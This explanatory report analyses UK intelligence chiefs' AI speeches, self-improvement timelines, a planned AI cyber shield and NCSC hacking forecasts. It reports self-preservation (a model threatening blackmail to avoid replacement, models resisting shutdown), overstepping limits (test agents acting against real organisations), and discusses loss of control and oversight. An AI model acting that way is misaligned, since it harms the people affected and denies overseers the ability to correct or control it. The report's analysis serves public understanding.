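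That week's other warning was about cryptography already in use. Gulf News reports that the AI industry and the US National Security Agency said rapidly advancing AI could undermine the defences protecting online banking and sensitive government information. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), Britain's cyber agency confirmed that the concern arose from unpublished discoveries separate from Anthropic's lattice results. American officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but urged a faster switch to the newer systems.

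Metreweli can probably assess unpublished discoveries that outsiders cannot, or ask someone who has assessed them, because the NCSC is part of GCHQ. Her remark about cryptography is therefore the part of her warning most likely to draw on knowledge the public lacks, though it took up only part of a sentence.

### How AI could improve itself

She referred to "imminent recursive self-improvement" and said people needed mechanisms to ensure that AI's capabilities "don't surge beyond our ability to oversee or control them".

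Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Lin explains in *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China* (2026) that a system that helps build a better successor gives that successor a chance to help build a better one still. People currently run this cycle. A researcher has an idea, writes code to try it, runs an experiment on many chips, reads the results and decides what to do next. AI agents already do some of these jobs, and if they could do all of them well, the cycle would no longer need people.

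The pace of progress would then depend on which parts of the work AI can speed up. In the runaway case that people fear, each new model makes every part of the work twice as fast. If people need 12 months to develop the first model, the next takes six months, the one after that takes three, and an infinite series of models would arrive within two years.

But if six of the original 12 months were spent waiting for chips to finish their calculations, and AI couldn't shorten that wait, the next model would take nine months and the one after it seven and a half. However clever the models became, none would take less than six months. Progress would also slow if each improvement were harder to find than the last. If the work became twice as hard with each model and AI also became twice as fast at it, every new model would still take 12 months.

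Even the slower cases would make oversight harder. AISI could still be testing one model when the next was ready. Faults could also pass from one model to the next, because developers already use AI to grade the answers of models in training. If the grader gives slightly higher scores to answers that sound confident than to answers that are right, the new model will learn to sound confident, and it may pass on the same bias when it grades its successor. People would have to spot the fault in work they no longer did themselves.

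Self-improvement could help with safety too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) points out that an automated AI researcher could work on alignment. That would be very useful if people could tell whether its research was any good.

### How near is "imminent"?

In a loose sense, recursive self-improvement had already begun when Metreweli spoke, because AI was helping to build AI. OpenAI reported in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". This system can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, also working under human supervision, by March 2028, 15 months after the Doha speech.

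OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model for its users. Some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of AI agents in a day.

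A doubling in seven months is fast but hard to interpret, because researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. They may avoid tasks that look hopeless, which would make the agents seem more capable than they are. But they probably also give harder tasks to better agents, in which case the success rate understates the improvement. OpenAI did say in September that its agents were handling increasingly complex tasks.

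The figures also leave out much of a researcher's work. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to release a system. An agent that finishes every three-hour task perfectly might still choose poorly which tasks to do. OpenAI expects bottlenecks to make overall progress slower than progress on its individual measures.

Some researchers expect a much longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040. Full automation goes well beyond the start of self-improvement, so Erdil and Metreweli may disagree less than it appears from their dates. Erdil is on the cautious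 side of the debate, but even a 20% chance within about two years would be enough to worry most security officials.

Metreweli described self-improving AI as "imminent" as though everyone already accepted it, and the press accounts contain no definition, date or probability. The evidence supports her if she meant that agents will soon do most of the routine work of AI research, but it is much weaker if she meant that laboratories will soon be able to manage without human researchers.

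Companies can decide how far to pursue self-improvement, which the word "imminent" also obscures. OpenAI said in September that rapid recursive self-improvement was not necessarily something "we should pursue". At about the same time, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). But OpenAI is also aiming for an automated researcher by 2028, and it may not slow down much unless its competitors do.

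### "We're with the labs"

To explain why people should listen to MI6 on this subject, Metreweli said the service had "an unusual and privileged view of both the promise and the peril" because "we're with the labs, we are alive to the algorithms". Constantin adds that MI6 adopted AI early and works with American and industry partners as well as the laboratories.

"With the labs" could mean that MI6 gets occasional briefings, that its officers see unreleased models at work, or something in between. The phrase presumably doesn't cover Chinese labs, whose secrets MI6 would have to obtain by spying. Like MI5, MI6 depends on what the companies choose to show it, and they have commercial reasons to make their technology look powerful, though some of their disclosures are unlikely to help sales.

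Lin gives several public examples, mostly from Anthropic. In 2025 its researchers gave Claude Opus 4 access to a fictional company's emails, which showed that an engineer was about to replace the model and was having an affair. In most runs, the model threatened to expose the affair. The researchers had designed the test to make blackmail a last resort, so it is evidence of what a model can do with few other options, but little evidence of how often models behave this way in ordinary use. In October 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors that AI models, including its own, had shown self-preserving behaviour such as trying to resist shutdown.

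Some of the companies' staff have gone further than Metreweli. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September and accused both of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said Coxon was right and put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than one in ten. He also said the company still had no plan for aligning a superintelligence. Anyone who followed these statements could have reached Metreweli's conclusion about control without privileged access.

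### Three requests to developers

She asked developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai" to let independent evaluators test the most advanced models before release. She also wanted them to put defenders first when a model has serious offensive abilities, and to keep a human at the decision point as AI systems gain autonomy.

Testing before release matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company that finds a dangerous ability in a model on its own computers can restrict it the same day. Once other people have downloaded the model, the company can publish a safer version but can't make them delete the old one. "Released models cannot be recalled," Metreweli said, calling release "a one-way door". The Chinese company Alibaba said in August that people had downloaded its Qwen models more than three billion times in six months.

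Anthropic has gone some way towards independent testing. In October it let six researchers from METR, a nonprofit, see about as much as its own risk assessors do. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, although Anthropic can make it leave out certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of how the models are built.

Metreweli also said that AISI receives 0.004% of global AI spending, or about £4 in every £100,000. The figure compares one country's institute with the whole world's spending on AI, so it greatly understates total spending on safety. But it gives some idea of how outmatched a public body is when it tests the products of the world's richest companies.

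Metreweli's request to put defenders first would probably mean giving software companies, banks and hospitals access to a model before the public gets it, so they could use it to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. Developers would have to decide who counts as a defender. An American company might include a British hospital but hesitate over a Chinese bank, although she was asking both the United States and China for help.

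Testing before release would do little about the danger she called imminent. A laboratory could use a model for months to develop its successor without ever releasing the first model. Anthropic's lattice results came from an internal model, which shows how much a model can do before release. To oversee self-improvement, evaluators would need to test models while developers were using them inside the laboratory. Her third request, for a human at the decision point, does apply inside the laboratory, but it would achieve little if that person had to approve hundreds of experiments an hour without time to understand them.

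### Crisis lines with China

Metreweli acknowledged that China challenges British security, but said the two countries could agree on "crisis hotlines and incident reporting", testing, and the principle that "humans, not algorithms, must remain in control". She praised Chinese laboratories' work on open-weight models and said the Chinese government had "a valuable voice" in managing AI. Euronews' *UK spy chief describes a new era of "unpeace"* (2026) highlighted her remark that "we must talk" to China.

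The proposal follows from her earlier remarks about misunderstanding. If an AI agent escaped from a test in Britain and attacked a Chinese electricity company, officials in Beijing might trace the attack to British computers and suspect GCHQ. With a crisis line, a British official could tell them within minutes that the attack was an accident and explain how to block the agent. The AISI incident in August, when agents in a cyber test acted against real organisations, makes this scenario less far-fetched than it would have sounded in 2025.

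The Chinese officials would still have to believe the call, and a British spy who had ordered the attack would tell the same story. Incident reporting could help if each country had already told the other about smaller accidents that it could have kept quiet. But a government that reports an accident also reveals where its systems are weak, and MI6 would certainly be interested in any weakness China reported.

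Moore had challenged China in 2023 to put its words about accurate and objective AI into practice. Metreweli suggested specific arrangements, though the press did not report whether China had shown any interest in them. She said in Doha that MI6 engages adversaries through "quiet channels" and that they were often just as concerned about the changes in the world.

### Burnham's plan for the G20

Five days before the speech, on 30 November, Burnham called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office published the call as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He warned that AI might be close to a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. He plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of leading industrial and developing economies, to negotiate an agreement called the Manchester Compact.

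Metreweli said Britain would use the presidency to seek a global agreement on what she called "AI for Good". Her proposals closely match the four parts of Burnham's plan.

| Burnham's proposed compact | Metreweli in Doha |
|---|---|
| Human oversight of AI | A human at the decision point |
| Disclosure of risks and incidents | Incident reporting with China |
| Independent checks | Independent testing before release |
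| Beneficial use | "AI for Good" |

She also endorsed the government's preference for voluntary action. King Charles had gathered industry executives that week to launch principles for responsible AI. Metreweli said the King and Burnham both recognised that regulation would lag behind the technology, so people should not "wait to be compelled" and should develop "an adaptive moral framework". But regulation lags partly because governments choose to wait. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham had indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law.

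An agreement would mean little without the United States, where several of the leading laboratories are. John Ratcliffe, director of the CIA, MI6's closest partner abroad, responded to Metreweli's remarks the same day at a defence conference in California. He talked mostly about AI's potential benefits for disease research and food and water security, and said that "like any technology" it needed proper direction. His response was polite, but much less alarmed than her talk of catastrophe.

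### Intelligence judgement or diplomatic campaign?

Much of the speech looks like support for a campaign. Metreweli spoke at a diplomatic conference in the same week as Burnham, made nearly the same proposals and promoted his G20 plan by name. The government published the speech on its website under both the Foreign Office's and MI6's names. She asked others to act, whereas an intelligence assessment normally tells ministers what is happening, how likely it is to get worse and how confident the analysts are.

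She may still have been sincere. Ministers may have adopted the policy partly because the intelligence services had warned them in private, in which case Burnham was repeating MI6's message as much as she was repeating his. The two speeches sounded alike for one or both of these reasons, and their texts alone don't show which. They should therefore not count as two independent warnings.

Her claims also differ in how much MI6 could add to them. The service's ordinary work includes finding out whether a terrorist group or a foreign state is trying to build a weapon with AI, and she said it was tracking such risks. British officials knew of discoveries in cryptography that the public had not seen. Whether AI will soon take over AI research is mainly a technical question, and the best public evidence on it comes from AI companies. MI6 might know something valuable about a secretive laboratory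 abroad, but she would have had good reason to leave that out of a speech. Her public remarks on self-improvement went no further than what OpenAI and Anthropic's own staff had already published.

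## GCHQ directors' speeches on AI, 2021 to 2026

GCHQ director Anne Keast-Butler called AI "an unstoppable force" in a lecture at Bletchley Park on 27 May 2026, where she also confirmed plans for a national cyber defence system that would use AI agents. Six months later, Metreweli asked developers and governments to keep humans in control of AI. Unlike the heads of MI5 and MI6, GCHQ's directors first approached AI through China and the question of who would write the rules for new technology.

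### Fleming and the "global operating system"

Sir Jeremy Fleming gave both of his main lectures on technology before most people had used a chatbot. In *Director's 2021 Vincent Briscoe Lecture*, given online to Imperial College London in April, Fleming (2021) said Britain faced "a moment of reckoning" because the West might not shape the technologies it would depend on. He compared the threat from Russia to a flaw in a single phone app, which could be serious, though the owner could probably replace the app. China, he said, had the potential to "control the global operating system". Early in the lecture, he mentioned AI as one of the subjects GCHQ had begun to discuss more openly. The agency had published a paper on AI ethics earlier that year.

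One of his main concerns was technical standards, the agreed rules that let equipment from different makers work together. In his October 2022 speech at RUSI, *If China is the Question, What is the Answer?* (Fleming, 2022), he gave the fuller example of New IP, a Chinese proposal to change how data travels across the internet. Its backers took it to the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, in 2018. Fleming said it would have led to more government control and tracking, and he was relieved that it had not caught on there.

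A standard could require every device to prove its owner's identity before the network will carry a message. A country that bought equipment built to that standard because it was cheap would also get an easy way to cut off a journalist, even if nobody in its government had asked for one.

Fleming called technology "a battleground for control, values and influence". By control he meant the Chinese Communist Party's power over markets, other countries and its own citizens, whereas McCallum's phrase "human oversight and control" in 2025 referred to people's power over machines. Fleming, like McCallum at Stanford in 2023, assumed that a government could direct the technology it owned. Even Fleming's 2021 phrase "existential threat to our way of life" referred to rivals who did not share British values.

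AI hardly figured in the 2022 lecture, which Fleming gave seven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He chose quantum computing as his example of a technology that Britain had to master. He also worried about the supply of advanced chips from Taiwan, but he said they mattered for phones and weapons.

Jeremy Fleming told the RUSI audience that Chinese dominance of technology was "not inevitable", and asked them to think beyond "the illusion of the inevitable".

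### Keast-Butler's 2024 speech on generative AI and China

Keast-Butler, a mathematician, had led GCHQ for a year when she spoke at CYBERUK, the NCSC's annual conference, in Birmingham in May 2024. She said generative AI was improving exponentially, faster than even its developers had expected (Keast-Butler, 2024, *CYBERUK 2024*). GCHQ wanted to help build security and safety into AI, learn how adversaries used it or planned to, and use it to improve its own work.

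Most of what she said about the dangers concerned crime. She said offenders were using AI to create increasingly severe child abuse material and fraudsters were using it to write convincing emails. Others, she said, were using it to break into systems, spread disinformation and improve ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. She described all this as already happening but gave no figures or cases. McCallum said much less about AI in his threat update five months later. They did not necessarily disagree, because online fraud and hacking are much closer to GCHQ's daily work than to MI5's.

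She also said GCHQ now devoted "more resource to China than any other single mission", though that mission covers far more than AI. Her examples included the hacking of the Electoral Commission and China's efforts to shape technical standards, which had been Fleming's theme.

At the same time, she named AI safety as a subject on which Britain wanted to engage with China, and said it mattered that China had signed the declaration at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. The idea that British intelligence could support talks with China about AI therefore predated Metreweli's much more specific proposal in Doha for crisis lines and incident reporting.

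### The Bletchley Park lecture

Keast-Butler gave GCHQ's first annual lecture at its wartime home, where the government had also held the 2023 summit. ThePrint's *Russia scaling up ‘hybrid activity’ against Europe, from seabed to cyberspace* (2026) includes the full text. She began with Alastair Denniston, GCHQ's first director, who wrote to a women's college in Cambridge in January 1939, months before war broke out, to ask for its best talent. She wanted businesses to prepare for AI with the same foresight.

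She called AI "an unstoppable force with great opportunity" and "also a force with risks". The press made this sound more alarming. SecurityWeek's *UK Cyberspying Chief Calls AI ‘an Unstoppable Force’ and Warns About Russia*, an Associated Press report, opened with a warning that the force "is being weaponized" in ways that fall just short of traditional warfare. CyberScoop's *UK spy chief labels AI ‘unstoppable force’* combined the same two remarks.

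Near the start of the lecture, Keast-Butler said technology companies were releasing AI products at a remarkable pace, "with untold consequences, as algorithms are weaponised". Much later, just after describing how GCHQ was using AI, she called it unstoppable. In context, that remark sounds as much like encouragement as alarm.

### Old flaws, found faster

Her most specific claim about the newest models was that they were "rapidly unearthing fault lines" in technologies people rely on every day. Computer Weekly's *National cyber shield could be ready in five years* links this to models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which can find thousands of unknown flaws in common software.

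In a typical flaw, a programmer sets aside memory for a name of up to 100 characters but forgets to check the length. If an attacker sends 5,000 characters, the surplus spills into neighbouring memory, where it can change what the program does next. To find this mistake, someone has to read the code, guess where a check is missing, send a test message and see whether the program crashes. An AI agent can repeat that cycle day and night, over millions of lines that no person has had time to reread.

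"Fault lines" is a fair description because the flaws existed before AI found them. But GCHQ has competing interests, because the NCSC wants companies to repair flaws, while Britain's hackers can exploit the ones that remain. Keast-Butler said the National Cyber Force, in which GCHQ works with the armed forces, carries out operations "every single day". She did not say whether AI was helping Britain's hackers as much as its enemies' hackers.

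She also expected quantum computers to break today's encryption, but did not mention that AI might weaken it first. Six months later, American officials were urging a faster switch to newer encryption amid concern that AI might weaken current systems before quantum computers could break them.

### The narrowing window and the risk of miscalculation

Keast-Butler warned of "a narrowing window for the UK and our allies to stay ahead" in technology and data as a whole. Her reasons included automated warfare in Ukraine and Iran, the speed at which companies release AI products, and China's rise as a "tech superpower". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The U.K.’s top spy says the window to stay ahead of China*, named Russia alongside China in the headline, but Keast-Butler named only China as a technological rival in that part of her speech.

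She did not say how long the window would stay open or how anyone would know it had closed. "Stay ahead" also implies that Britain and its allies are ahead now. In AI, that lead depends heavily on a few American companies, which Britain does not control.

She was describing "a space between peace and war", not AI, when she said that the risk of miscalculation was "as high as I've ever seen it" after three decades in national security. She turned to technology later in the speech. A miscalculation could begin with a cargo ship dragging its anchor across an undersea cable. If Britain mistook an accident for Russian sabotage, or the reverse, one side might respond in a way the other did not expect.

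In Doha, Metreweli linked this kind of misjudgement to AI when she warned about adding autonomous tools to a world already in "unpeace". Keast-Butler had mentioned both the tension and the technology without linking them.

### How the cyber shield would work

Keast-Butler announced that GCHQ had drawn up a "blueprint" for a national system that would build AI agents into "machine speed cyber defence". She did not call it a shield or give a date. The aim of having it running within five years, or by about 2031, comes from briefings that accompanied her lecture. The idea had become public in April, when the security minister, Dan Jarvis, asked AI companies at CYBERUK in Glasgow to work with the government on this "generational endeavour" (Jarvis, 2026, *Security Minister’s speech to CYBERUK 2026*).

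Officials have described the agents' job in different ways. In April the government wanted AI to find and repair software flaws, according to Computer Weekly. In May, Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Chief Urges Action as AI Reshapes Cyber Threats* reported from the briefing that the agents would "detect and flag" threats. The NCSC's plan, published in July, again included repairs.

Whether an agent only flags suspicious activity or also acts on it matters a great deal. Suppose an agent at a water company detects a login to the pump controls at three in the morning. If it only flags the login, a person has to wake up and decide what to do, and a fast attacker may have finished by then. If it blocks the account at once, it may stop an attack or lock out an engineer dealing with a burst main.

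The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* explains that the July plan pairs "red" agents, which probe a system for weaknesses, with "blue" agents, which defend it. At an electricity company, a red agent might find that a former employee's account still works. A blue agent would close the account, check whether anyone had misused it, and alert the agents at other companies so they could look for the same problem. Some measures could apply nationwide, such as blocking a website that hackers use to spread malware.

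The NCSC already does part of this, scanning British networks for weaknesses in some form. No system can yet repair those weaknesses entirely by itself, and the NCSC accepts that some functions need "significant progress in research". The NCSC's 2026 annual review, in *Cyber Shield* (2026), still describes the project as a programme "to build" detection, analysis and response.

Reports differ slightly on whom GCHQ's planned national AI cyber defence system would protect. Computer Weekly lists energy, water, healthcare, transport and finance. Newswav's *GCHQ draws up plans for world-first national AI cyber defence system* adds airlines, telecoms firms and other major companies, and says the aim is to make attacks like the one on Jaguar Land Rover dramatically less likely. Testing will start with government and critical sectors, so small firms may wait a long time for any direct benefit.

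### Cost and safeguards

Published accounts of the shield don't include its cost. In April the UK Government promised £90 million for cyber security, but that money is for small and medium-sized businesses. The total cost would be hard to estimate before anyone has decided how many organisations will take part, or whether they or the taxpayer will pay for the AI.

The NCSC has published more about safeguards, but so far only as requirements for a future system. ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'* reports that the AI must be reliable and explainable, and that each system's owners must authorise the AI to make significant changes. Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* (2026) adds that agents would work within limits set by owners, government bodies or regulators. A hospital, for example, might let an agent block a suspicious email but not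 restart a machine in intensive care.

Authorisation could mean that a person approves each change or that the owner gives the agent general permission in advance. Approving each change is safer but gives up much of the speed that justifies the project. With general permission, the owner has to trust that the agent will keep to its limits.

A month after the NCSC published its plan, AISI disclosed that agents in a cyber test had acted against real organisations outside their task. Those agents were doing much the same job as the shield's red agents, which would work inside power and water companies. The blue agents would need permission to change the systems they protect, so a hacker who took one over could change those systems too.

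### Doubts from the security industry

The sharpest complaint came from Jon Abbott, who runs the security company ThreatAware. He told Infosecurity Magazine that the five-year aim was startling because the latest models would find and exploit gaps long before the shield was ready. The aim also fits poorly with the narrowing window Keast-Butler described. The NCSC's July plan has no timeline but proposes to "test, iterate, scale", so some parts of the shield could arrive much earlier than others.

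Defenders also have good reason to move more slowly. *One does not simply defend agentically*, an NCSC blog post from September, starts from the premise that they "can't use AI in the same way attackers can". A criminal can still break in with an agent that fails nine times out of ten, but a defender's agent that wrongly shuts down one hospital system in ten causes the kind of harm it was meant to prevent.

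Other experts doubted that British organisations could use the shield even if it worked. Michael Adjej of the security company Illumio told Computer Weekly that many rely on old equipment and are slow to patch it. An agent might find a flaw in a hospital scanner within seconds, but that helps little if the manufacturer stopped issuing fixes years ago. Kevin Marriott of Immersive, a cyber training company, asked whether anyone would act on the agents' findings or whether they would "disappear into the abyss".

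Michael Jepson, who tests companies' defences for CybaVerse, thought the plan addressed the wrong problem. The organisations he sees are typically vulnerable because of weak passwords, badly configured systems and poor monitoring, not sophisticated AI attacks. Keast-Butler would probably agree about the basics, since she told the public to replace passwords with passkeys, which a fake website cannot steal. But Jepson's evidence comes from past breaches, and attackers will have less need for weak passwords if AI makes obscure flaws easy to find.

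Pete Luban of AttackIQ replied similarly. He accepted that future defences would be of little use if organisations left simple weaknesses open, but said security teams could not wait for AI attacks to mature before adapting. All these commentators work for companies that sell security products or services, so they have an interest in what the government builds and what it leaves to the market. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, has less reason to criticise the plan but also acknowledged "significant delivery challenges".

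### If nobody can stop AI

Keast-Butler discussed the choices a country still has if AI is unstoppable, namely how quickly to adopt it and how well to defend itself. Near the end of the lecture she said Britain must "go as fast as we can, but with our eyes wide open". She asked businesses to improve their security and invited technology companies to work with GCHQ, which already had partnerships with frontier laboratories. She did not ask those laboratories to delay a model or let outsiders test it before release.

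"Unstoppable" is close to the truth for Britain acting alone. If Parliament banned advanced AI tomorrow, American and Chinese companies would carry on developing it. Metreweli also pointed out in Doha that nobody can recall a released model. But the most powerful future models do not exist yet, and only a few companies have the chips and money to train them. Those companies could slow down, as OpenAI's chief scientist urged in autumn 2026, or governments could make them. Agreement would be very hard to reach, for political rather than technological reasons.

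Fleming's advice about the illusion of the inevitable concerned which country would lead, while Keast-Butler was talking about whether the technology would advance, so they did not contradict each other. Still, his point applies to both cases, because people who believe they cannot change an outcome have less reason to try.

McCallum and Metreweli gave human choice a larger role than Keast-Butler did. In October 2026 McCallum said the danger depended partly on whether governments put effective guardrails in place. In Doha, Metreweli asked for testing before release, a human at the decision point, and mechanisms to keep AI from becoming more capable than people can control. Neither called for a halt, and Keast-Butler had also said that people must "harness and secure" AI, so the three may agree on much. But Keast-Butler mainly addressed people who have to defend themselves against AI, while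 Metreweli also addressed those who build it. Timing may explain some of the difference, because Keast-Butler spoke before the AISI incident became public.

GCHQ's directors do not appear to have raised loss of control in a major speech. Keast-Butler came closest at Bletchley Park, when she said that "as AI gains increased autonomy" everyone had an "intergenerational duty" to secure it for good. But an autonomous system can still do what its owner wants, and she did not suggest that one might resist correction. In 2024 she had listed "safety" among GCHQ's aims for AI development. Specialists often use that word to include loss of control, but she did not define it.

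In October 2025 McCallum had said people would expect GCHQ to be "thinking deeply" about loss of control. Seven months later, GCHQ's director did not raise the subject or tell the audience what GCHQ had concluded, although she was speaking where the 2023 summit had discussed it. She did refer to the speeches that McCallum and Metreweli had given at the end of 2025, saying that the three services "see the world in similar ways". She may have thought that talk of AI escaping control would distract company directors from the security work she wanted them to do that week. She may also have been reluctant to raise it while GCHQ was asking the public to trust AI agents with the defence of essential services.

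## Written forecasts from the National Cyber Security Centre

Analysts at the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, published assessments of AI and hacking in January 2024, May 2025 and 2026. They gave a probability range for most of their judgements, so outsiders can compare the earlier ones with what happened. Keast-Butler gave no probability when she warned that AI was finding "fault lines" in everyday technology.

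The analysts combine classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and public sources. When the minister Pat McFadden presented the 2025 assessment at CYBERUK, he said the government was "declassifying an intelligence assessment", according to Tech Monitor. These documents are therefore probably closer to what ministers read in private than any speech is.

### How the probability yardstick works

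British intelligence analysts share a scale called the probability yardstick, so that one minister does not take "likely" to mean slightly better than even while another takes it to mean nearly certain. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, who sets standards for analysts across government, is responsible for the scale.

| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 5% or less |
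| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

The gaps between the bands are deliberate, since few analysts could defend a distinction between 20% and 21%. "Realistic possibility" is the easiest term to misread. In conversation it might describe a one-in-ten chance of rain, but on the yardstick it means a slightly less than even chance. The word "could", like McCallum's "may", is not on the scale.

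"We assess" marks what follows as a judgement, not an established fact. A confidence level, usually high, moderate or low, describes how good the evidence behind a judgement is. Confidence is separate from probability. Anyone can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. An analyst might also put the chance of an attack at 50% after reading one second-hand report, but with low confidence, because the next report could change the estimate completely.

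Neither the 2024 nor the 2025 assessment gives a confidence level for its judgements. Readers can see that the analysts thought something 80–90% likely, but not whether that estimate was based on intercepted messages or was an informed guess.

### January 2024: familiar attacks, done better

The first assessment, the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, covered about two years.

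| Judgement | Term and probability | Period | Who |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks | Almost certainly (95% or more) | Two years | All types of attacker |
| Only groups with good data, expertise and money will make sophisticated use of AI | Highly likely (80–90%) | To 2025 | Mainly highly capable states |
| Attackers will achieve the more advanced uses | Unlikely (25–35%) | Before 2025 | Mainly highly capable states |
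| Easier break-ins will add to ransomware | Likely (55–75%) | Two years | Novice criminals, hackers for hire, activists |
| A market in AI-enabled tools will improve what attackers can do | Almost certainly (95% or more) | 2025 and beyond | Criminals and states |

The analysts expected AI to help unskilled hackers most with phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive message to steal a password or plant malicious software. A chatbot that writes fluent English is a bigger help to a novice who writes it clumsily than to a foreign intelligence service, which already employs fluent writers. The analysts expected AI to give states and organised criminals only "minimal uplift" in moving through a network after the first break-in, and to give novices none.

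The National Cyber Security Centre also assumed that there would be no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI" during the forecast period, and said this assumption needed regular review. Stating the assumption makes the forecast more useful, because readers know what would make it out of date.

### May 2025: a forecast to 2027

The NCSC's second assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, focused more on software flaws. Its analysts were especially concerned about zero-days, flaws that have no fix yet.

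| Judgement | Term and probability | Period | Who |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will make hacking more effective, and attacks more frequent and intense | Almost certainly (95% or more) | To 2027 | All types of attacker |
| The most significant development will be AI that helps to find and exploit flaws | Highly likely (80–90%) | Near term | No particular group |
| AI will improve the discovery and use of zero-days | Highly likely (80–90%) | To 2027 | Skilled attackers who can adapt or build models |
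| AI-enabled hacking tools will spread to more groups | Highly likely (80–90%) | To 2027 | States, criminals, commercial suppliers |
| Critical systems will become more vulnerable if defences lag or stay the same | Realistic possibility (40–50%) | By 2027 | Advanced attackers |
| Someone will develop fully automated advanced attacks | Unlikely (25–35%) | To 2027 | Skilled attackers |
| Everyone will have access to AI for cyber defence | Remote chance (5% or less) | By 2027 | Defenders |

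Five of the six key judgements at the front of this assessment contain the words "almost certainly". Several of these describe trends that had already begun, and a prediction that AI will "continue" to help hackers is unlikely to be wrong. The less certain judgements, further down the page, are a better test of the analysts' skill.

The analysts also wrote that "technical surprise is likely". On the yardstick, that puts the chance of something they had not foreseen at 55–75%.

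### Richard Horne's speeches in 2026

Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, warned at CYBERUK in April 2026 of a "perfect storm" of geopolitical tension and rapid technological change, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber ‘Perfect Storm’ Driven by Tech Advances* (2026) reported. The NCSC was handling four "nationally significant" incidents a week, most of which now came from hostile governments rather than criminals, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). Computer Weekly's *Nation states responsible for ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks against UK* added that states were responsible "directly or indirectly", so the majority could include attacks by hackers who work for a government without belonging to it.

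On 17 June Horne gave the annual security lecture at RUSI. He said the NCSC had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical national infrastructure and the organisations that support it in the year to May, and believed about 75% were linked to states. The Record's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure* (2026) presented this as a share of all attacks on infrastructure, but Horne's figure covers only incidents the NCSC managed. States' share of all attacks is probably lower, because a water company can often deal with an ordinary fraudster by itself and has more reason to call the NCSC when it suspects a foreign intelligence service. The figure also does not measure how many attackers used AI.

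Horne said adversaries were "prepositioning", which means breaking into a network and staying there quietly so they can disrupt it in a future conflict. His main example was Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-linked campaign against American infrastructure. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber-Attacks on UK Critical Infrastructure, NCSC Warns* (2026) quotes his warning that "many vulnerabilities that organizations tolerate today will be exploited in conflict tomorrow".

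The NCSC judged that by 2028 attackers would use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across British infrastructure. Suppose a water company has 300 pumping stations, each with a 20-year-old controller that contains a known flaw. Repairing it means stopping the pumps, so the company puts the job off. The company has been fairly safe because few hackers know that model of controller and attacking each station takes time. An AI agent could read the manual in seconds and try to exploit the flaw at all 300 stations in one night.

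Reports disagree about how probable the NCSC thought this was. RUSI's summary of the lecture says "likely", but The Record and Infosecurity Magazine both quote "highly likely". A minister's answer to Parliament on 8 July also quoted "highly likely", according to EconoTimes' *UK Cyber Agency Warns AI Malware Could Target Critical Infrastructure* (2026). "Highly likely" is almost certainly the correct version. It means a probability of 80–90%, whereas "likely" means 55–75%, and an infrastructure company might reasonably spend more in response to the higher figure.

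Horne also argued that companies should stop treating cyber security as a "risk" to manage and think of it as a "contest". This is slightly at odds with his analysts' percentages, because hackers and their victims can react to a forecast and to each other. If the 2028 forecast persuades water companies to replace their old controllers, it may prevent the attacks and so appear to have been wrong.

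### New forecasts for 2028

The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026) followed the 2025 assessment and extended the forecast period to 2028. The agency's annual review, published on 3 November, also included forecasts for that year.

| Judgement | Term and probability | Period | Who |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ransomware attack on British infrastructure will involve AI-powered malware | Highly likely (80–90%) | By 2028 | No particular group |
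| States will routinely use AI hacking to pursue their geopolitical goals | Highly likely (80–90%) | By 2028 | China, Russia and others |
| China intends to use AI against British infrastructure | Highly likely (80–90%) | Already | China |
| AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile operations | Highly likely (80–90%) | No date | Hostile states and criminals |

Constantin (2026) explains in *NCSC annual review* that the analysts thought China probably had the intent and was the best placed to act on it. Intent does not mean an attack is coming soon, and China has repeatedly denied accusations of this kind.

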